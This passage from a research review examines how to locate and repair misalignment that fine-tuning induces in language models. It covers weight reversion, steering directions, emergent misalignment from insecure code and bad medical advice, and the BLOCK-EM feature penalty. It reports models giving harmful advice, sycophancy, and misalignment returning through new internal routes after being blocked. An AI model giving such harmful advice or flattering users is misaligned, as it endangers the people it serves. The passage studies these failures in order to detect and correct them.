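The samples are also small. With 27 safe answers out of 36, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 59% to 86%, and this interval does not account for differences between training runs. The researcher used only one random seed. In a second test, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same kind of training, reverting units raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the base model. This worked only after the researcher loosened the limit on changes to the science score. With the original limit, the search stopped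 at five units, and reverting them had little effect.

A capability test detects only the kind of damage it measures. In related tests on personality traits, the same researcher switched off parts of a chat model to make it less sycophantic, meaning less ready to agree with the user regardless of the facts. The three highest-scoring units were heads in the first layer, and the model still passed the science test with each one switched off. But its agreeableness score, normally 99%, fell to 51%, 57% and 82%.

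The researcher also stored one layer at a time at very low precision. Doing this to layer 19 cut the sycophancy score from 97% to 55%, while the score on a set of science questions of similar length fell by 17 points. For agreeableness and risk-seeking, no layer lowered the trait score more than it lowered the science score. Without that comparison, ordinary damage to the model would have looked like evidence of where those traits are located.

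### A score that moves without the behaviour

The researcher also tried to reproduce the bad medical behaviour in the base model. They computed a "bad advice" direction by subtracting the base model's average internal state from the fine-tuned model's on the same medical prompts. They then added this direction to the base model at one layer, scaled to half the size of that model's internal state.

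Before the edit, the base model favoured the safe option by an average of 25.1 logits. Adding the direction reduced this to −0.2, while a random direction of the same size left it at 19.9. By this measure, the direction had wiped out the model's preference for safe advice. The written answers to 15 questions changed much less:

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
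| Base model plus random direction | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Base model plus extracted direction | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned model without the direction | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The extracted and random directions differed by only one unsafe answer. The extracted direction may still have some effect, since it left three fewer safe answers, but 15 questions are too few to be sure. A margin of −0.2 also means the model had almost no average preference between the options, rather than a preference for bad advice.

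The multiple-choice score also ranked the prompts wrongly. Telling the fine-tuned model to be safe gave a margin of 12.7 logits, slightly above the 11.7 from including three safe examples. But when the model wrote out its answers, the examples produced more than twice as many safe answers as the instruction did.

A multiple-choice test usually scores a single token, such as "A" or "B", so an edit can change the score by making a letter more likely, regardless of the answer it stands for. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built a steering direction from questions in which the letters A, B and C stood for taboo, normal and expected behaviour. They then reassigned the letters and added the same direction. In all five new arrangements, the scores moved more towards the original letter than towards the original meaning. On a different set of moral judgements,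 though, the meaning had the larger effect.

Gao and colleagues also tested published directions on two Llama-2 chat models. One direction greatly increased refusals on multiple-choice questions but not in written answers. Another increased sycophancy in written answers but not on multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss a real effect on written answers or show an effect that doesn't carry over to them.

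*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports closer agreement for sycophancy. Steering in one direction lowered the average rating of written answers from 2.29 to 1.35, and steering the other way raised it to 2.77. For hallucination, however, the average rating rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way the researchers steered, which looks more like general disturbance than control of the behaviour.

All three sets of experiments added directions to activations and did not change the weights. But the problem is in the scoring, so it can affect a reversion experiment in the same way.

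### Controls for a reversion experiment

No single control covers all these possibilities. The main ones are:

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Comparison with both original models | A mismatch that makes the mixed model worse than either |
| Random parts, equal in number and in the same layers | An effect that almost any such edit would have |
| Random parts whose weights moved equally far | An effect that comes from undoing more of the delta |
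| Tests of unrelated abilities and traits | General damage or a general nudge |
| Written answers as well as logits | A score that changes without the behaviour |
| Prompts held out from the selection | Parts that did well by luck on the selection prompts |
| Several random seeds | A result peculiar to one run |

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) applied several of these controls to GPT-2 small. The task was to complete a repeated list of four words. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn, used 100 prompts to choose the five heads with the largest effects, and measured their effects again on 100 other prompts.

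On the new prompts, zeroing one of the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. Zeroing a random head lowered it by an average of 0.029 when the head came from anywhere in the model and 0.051 when it came from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen five. The ranking of all the heads was also almost identical on the two halves of the prompts, so luck in the selection can't explain the result.

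The heads might still matter for many tasks, so Huang subtracted their effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, and about 8% of random sets had a difference at least that large. In a larger rerun with 500 prompts, the difference fell to 0.056, which about 27% of random sets matched. So the five heads may have been important for GPT-2's language processing in general, even though they passed a strict random control.

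Random controls can be especially easy to beat when the chosen part is a whole matrix. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling the attention key matrices in the early layers of a small Gemma model cut its responses to about a tenth of their normal length. Disabling an equal number of random weights had no such effect. The key matrices clearly matter, but this doesn't show that they carry a particular behaviour, because a model that can barely write will lose almost any behaviour one tests for.

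The number of random sets also limits how strong the evidence can be. If k of B random sets do at least as well as the chosen one, the usual estimate of the probability of such a result by chance is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With ten random sets, as in Haseeb and Tahir's tests of misaligned models, p cannot be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the chosen heads have a larger effect than every random set. With 1,000 sets, it can be as low as 0.001. Huang was able to use that many by averaging effects already measured for single heads. This shortcut ignores interactions between heads, so it can't replace tests that revert all the heads in each random set together.

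Two sets can contain the same number of weights even though fine-tuning moved one set further than the other. A simple measure of how far a set moved is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its weights. The random subsets that Liao and colleagues used in CLIP also had the weakness of not being matched on this distance.

*Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026) shows how much an adapter's size can matter. It proposes rebalancing the strengths of the directions in a trained adapter, which on average improved both performance on the adapter's task and the model's other abilities. Controls with the same overall energy (a measure of the adapter's size) recovered much of that benefit, so the particular rebalancing cannot explain all of it.

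*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends removing different amounts and comparing edits that do equal harm to general language ability. In a reversion experiment, researchers could move weights a quarter, half and three quarters of the way back to their base values. If the behaviour weakens steadily while unrelated scores stay about the same, general damage is an unlikely explanation. A mismatch between the reverted part and the rest of the model becomes more likely if the behaviour and the unrelated scores all collapse at the same point.

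Accuracy can miss a change in capability when it starts at 0% or 100%. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so its accuracy could not fall, although the log-probabilities of the right answers could. In the medical experiment, science accuracy stayed at 100% even though the margin changed.

An edit may also change something other than the intended part. Huang found existing code that was supposed to switch off single heads but zeroed a slice of the attention output after the heads' contributions had mixed. The measured effects were almost unrelated to those from the correct method, and the two lists of top five heads had none in common. A researcher who reverts weights could make a similar mistake by restoring rows of the output matrix instead of the columns that belong to a head. A short test that the other heads' contributions stay the same can catch this.

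Repeating the experiment with new seeds can show how much the control varies across random sets of heads, or how much the model's answers vary across samples of text. Only new training runs can show whether the same heads would matter if someone fine-tuned the model again.

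## Whether a result holds for other training runs and tells us where to edit

Suppose a well-controlled reversion experiment shows that ten attention heads are responsible for a fine-tuned model's harmful advice. Training the same base model on the same data again, with a new random seed or a different method, might produce a model that relies on other heads or gives no harmful advice.

Some of the same components turn up when a model is retrained. The safety neurons that preference training changed most were nearly the same in five runs, and three heads recurred in models misaligned by training on different topics. But those runs shared a base model and a training method, and just switching the optimiser to AdamW made sparse grafts much worse in RoBERTa.

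### One dataset, two training methods

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, changed the method and kept almost everything else fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, in which nothing draws attention to the flaws. They fine-tuned both the pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version, using rank-32 LoRA and full fine-tuning on each. They trained control models on the same number of secure answers.

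They then asked every model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Another language model judged the answers, counting only those that were both misaligned and coherent. The table pools four seeds, with 3,200 answers per row.

| Starting model | Method | Misaligned after insecure code | Difference from secure-code control, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | LoRA | 1.84% | +1.41 (0.47 to 2.78) |
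| Instruction-tuned | LoRA | 3.41% | +3.31 (0.84 to 6.28) |
| Pretrained | Full fine-tuning | 0.06% | −0.03 (−0.28 to 0.16) |
| Instruction-tuned | Full fine-tuning | 0.34% | +0.16 (−0.06 to 0.47) |

The rates of misaligned answers are low, but LoRA and full fine-tuning differ fairly consistently. Across five seeds, including one not in the table, no fully fine-tuned model exceeded 0.75%, while LoRA produced broad misalignment in four. In the remaining seed, the instruction-tuned LoRA model gave misaligned answers 0.12% of the time, the same rate as its control. Changing only the seed can therefore remove the behaviour a researcher wants to locate.

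The main comparison trained LoRA with a lower learning rate than full fine-tuning and on different hardware. In a single-seed check that used the same training program and learning rate for both methods, LoRA still gave 3.50% and 2.75%, compared with 0.12% and 0.00% for full fine-tuning.

LoRA and full fine-tuning also changed the models' activations differently. Drake and Eberstadt computed a misalignment direction in the residual stream, much as Haseeb and Tahir did. On a fixed set of texts, LoRA moved the models' activations towards this direction (cosines of 0.11 and 0.15) and full fine-tuning moved them away from it (−0.10 and −0.07). On a second set of texts, the instruction-tuned LoRA models also moved slightly away, though less than the fully fine-tuned one, so the ordering of the two methods is more reliable than the sign of the cosines.

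For the weights, they measured how much of the delta writes along the misalignment direction, compared with what one would expect for a random direction:

enrichment = ‖dᵀ × delta‖² / (‖delta‖² / n)

Here d is the direction scaled to length one, n is the number of coordinates in the residual stream, and a score of 1 is chance level. LoRA on insecure code scored 3.15 and 3.68 for the two starting models. LoRA on secure code scored 1.37 and 1.71, and full fine-tuning scored between 1.28 and 1.45 on either dataset. But the direction came from the misaligned answers of LoRA models, so the comparison favours LoRA. When Drake and Eberstadt used a direction built without those answers, every model scored between 1.04 and 1.49.

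The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning depends on the data and the size of the model. In the 32-billion-parameter models, training on bad medical advice produced misalignment rates of 25–29% with LoRA and 21–22% with full fine-tuning. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, LoRA training on insecure code never produced more than about 2%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter can't easily learn to write insecure code as a separate skill, so training strengthens a misaligned persona that the model already has. Consistent with this, misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, but the larger adapters also learned the training data better, so capacity may not be the only reason.

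They did not revert individual heads or neurons. Even if they had, a list of the heads that cause the LoRA model's broad misalignment would describe what LoRA did to Qwen2.5-32B. It would not apply to the fully tuned model, which has almost none.

### Answer length as a hidden cause

A difference between two models may also come from a property of the training data that nobody meant to vary. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. The brief safe training seemed to have made a lasting change, which someone might then try to locate in the weights.

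But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They did not establish why length mattered. Longer answers give the model more tokens to learn from per example and may also teach it a different style.

An artefact like this could make a reversion experiment pick out components that control answer length. As an invented example, suppose a judge calls 40% of short answers and 10% of long ones misaligned. A tuned model that writes 80% short answers then has a misalignment rate of 34%. If reverting some heads cuts the share of short answers to 20%, the rate falls to 16%, even though answers of a given length are just as harmful as before. The usual control, reverting random heads, would not reveal the mistake because it would not change answer length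 in this way. Researchers can guard against the mistake by matching lengths in the training data and by comparing answers of similar length before and after the reversion.

Rao and colleagues also looked for a sharp turn in the path of the adapter's weights during training, which earlier work had reported as an internal sign of misalignment. They saw a turn near step 200 of the first round, but it did not match the rise in misalignment and did not recur in later rounds. Their evidence comes from one model and mostly from one dataset.

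### Blocking the features that misalignment uses

If a behaviour depends on certain internal features, stopping training from strengthening them should prevent the behaviour. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes an activation as a combination of many learned features, most inactive at any moment.

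They first trained a model on bad financial advice with LoRA and looked for features at layer 20 of 32 that had changed most. From these they kept 20 that worked in both directions. Pushing such a feature one way made the base model misaligned, and pushing it the other way made the tuned model less so. They then went back to the base model and trained it again with a penalty:

total loss = task loss + λ × sum over the 20 features of max(0, shift towards misalignment)²

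The shift is the difference between a feature's activation in the model being trained and in a frozen copy of the base model. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to general questions were misaligned. The rate fell to 21% with λ at 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ at 100,000, though 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Penalising the same 20 features also worked in new training runs on other topics. With λ at 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93% across six topics, while the models still gave the bad advice in their training data almost as often. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because they had changed a lot, worked less well or not at all.

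This is good evidence that the features matter beyond one checkpoint, since blocking features found in one run suppressed misalignment in others. But the misalignment came back when training continued. After two passes through the data with λ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 blocked features had not switched back on.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered whether later layers had learned to produce the behaviour by themselves. They froze layers 21–32 and repeated the long training, and misalignment still returned. They also ran two activation-patching experiments on the model in which it had returned:

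| States replaced with the base model's | Result |
|---|---|
| One layer's states, on the prompt only | Earlier layers reduced misalignment more than later ones |
| Layer 20's state, at every generated token | 0% misaligned, 0% incoherent, 2% refusals |

In the second experiment, the layers after 20 kept their tuned weights, so those weights were not enough to produce misalignment without the tuned signal from earlier layers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that training had created another route through features at or before layer 20. Patching the whole state can't show which features those are.

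A new search found another 20 features at layer 20, with about 60% as much effect on average as the original set. Blocking both sets kept misalignment lower during long training. So the original features were important in the first run, but the behaviour did not require them. Reverting parts of the first model could not have shown this, because it involves no further training in which the model could learn a replacement.

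### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Researchers had already found in 2023 that locating information need not show where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, had learned in pretraining. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name until the model lost the answer, then restored the original activations at a few neighbouring layers:

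tracing effect = P(answer with noise, layers restored) − P(answer with noise)

They then used an editing method called ROME, which changes one MLP matrix, to replace each fact with a false one. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at layers with a large tracing effect. Over 652 facts, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the method's usual choice, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

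ROME's average success score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. That can't fully explain the result, though, because three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact, gave similar results. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply.

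Causal tracing restores activations, not weights, so results from it don't directly test weight reversion. A reversion is itself an edit, and measuring its effect shows what that edit does, but not that the same place is best for a different edit or for further training.

### Components that move during training

Some developers locate the parts a skill depends on and then train only those parts, hoping to leave other abilities alone. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, asked whether the same parts still matter once training is under way. They followed circuits, the weight matrices and connections that matter most for a task, through the fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Their measure of drift was

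circuit distance = sum over connections of |effect in the starting model − effect in the trained model|

where a connection's effect is how much the output changes when they replace the signal it carries. Circuits changed even for tasks the model had already mastered. On two pattern tasks and two factual ones in Mistral, attention components drifted two to three times as far as MLP components.

Some of this apparent drift may be noise. When the researchers located the circuit twice in the same trained model, using different data samples, the rankings of attention connections on the pattern tasks correlated at only about 0.6. The MLP rankings agreed better. An unstable measurement would give a sizeable distance even between two identical models, so the attention figures need a baseline from an unchanged model.

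Chen and colleagues ran a practical test that does not depend on this measure. They located 800 components in Mistral before training and updated only those. On arithmetic, this worked better than training every weight, but no better than training 800 random components with the same split between attention and MLPs, so knowing the circuit added little.

They also tested unlearning, which is training meant to remove an ability while preserving others. One target was knowledge of biology, and the other was induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. The forgetting score is the error rate on the target task.

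| Target | Components trained | Forgetting | Accuracy on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| Biology | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Biology | Located beforehand | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Induction | All | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Induction | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Induction | Located beforehand | 95.5% | 36.7% |

Chen and colleagues argue that localisation seems to work in published studies because these mostly target factual knowledge, which depends on the slower-moving MLPs. The results fit this explanation, since located components beat random ones by a larger margin on biology, though even there the margin is at most two points.

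To fix this, they propose predicting where the circuit will be after training. As a first test, they trained the model without restrictions, located the circuit in the finished model, then went back to the starting model and trained only those components. On arithmetic, this clearly improved accuracy on both the target task and the other one. This is more a demonstration than a practical method, because finding the components to train requires a complete training run. They suggest that gradients in the starting model might predict the circuit's location with less computation.

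Researchers also revert weights in the finished model, so the results might help someone choose which weights to train in a second run from the same starting point. They don't show whether the model would learn the same behaviour in that run.

### Reverting weights afterwards or freezing them beforehand

Freezing a component keeps it at its base values throughout training. Reverting it restores those values after training, but the rest of the model differs from what freezing would have produced, because the other weights were trained while the component was free to change.

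Suppose a model's output is the sum of two weights, both starting at 0, and the training target is 2. Gradient descent moves both weights to 1. Reverting one to 0 lowers the output to 1, so half the improvement is gone. If the researcher instead freezes that weight at 0 from the start, training moves the other to 2 and the output still reaches the target. Reverting a weight therefore measures how much the finished model relies on that weight's change, but the researcher has to freeze the weight and retrain to test whether training can reach the target without it.

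In this example freezing works better, since training can adapt to the restriction. However, Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, found that reverting worked slightly better. They trained four models of seven or eight billion parameters on mathematics problems in English. The table gives the models' average accuracy on a similar test, which was 78.4% before training.

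| Weights kept at base values | Frozen during training | Reset afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| First six and last two layers | 79.7% | 80.0% |
| First eight and last four layers | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| All attention weights, plus MLPs in the first six and last two layers | 79.4% | 79.8% |
| All layers except the first eight and last four | 78.2% | 78.9% |

Resetting matched or beat freezing in every row, but by at most 0.7 points. The gap was larger in a second comparison, where the researchers combined the middle layers of a mathematics-trained model with the outer layers of a language-trained one to improve mathematics in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The combined models averaged 21.5% when training updated all the weights in both source models, and 20.4% when it updated only the weights each would contribute. Bandarkar and Peng suggest that the extra weights make a good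 solution easier to reach during training, even though the final model discards their changes.

Removing a direction after training and opposing it during training can have opposite effects. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. Deleting the model's own misalignment direction from its activations cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. When they instead steered the model away from such a direction throughout training, the rate rose from 19.2% to 28.4%, averaged over three seeds. Steering along random directions lowered it to 12.0%.

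They suggest that training compensates for the steering by pushing harder towards misalignment. On insecure code with LoRA, however, deleting the direction during training reduced misalignment. These experiments changed activations rather than weights, but they are a reason to be cautious about using a reversion result to decide what to freeze.

### Repairing a single checkpoint

A developer with one faulty model may not need a result that holds for other training runs. If reverting certain neurons makes this model honest again and leaves its other abilities intact, the repair is useful even if training with a new seed would have damaged different neurons. The honesty repair by Shi and colleagues is valuable in this way. The developer can test the repair on the exact checkpoint, using prompts that played no part in choosing the neurons.

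A repair made for one model can also work where a more general one fails. Deleting the medical model's own misalignment direction roughly halved its misaligned answers. Deleting the direction found in an insecure-code model did not help the medical model, and neither did deleting one that Drake and Eberstadt had built without any misaligned fine-tune.

However, the developer has to repeat the search for each new model. The repair may also fail if training continues, as it did when features were blocked in Llama, so a developer who updates a repaired model needs to retest it and may have to locate the problem again.
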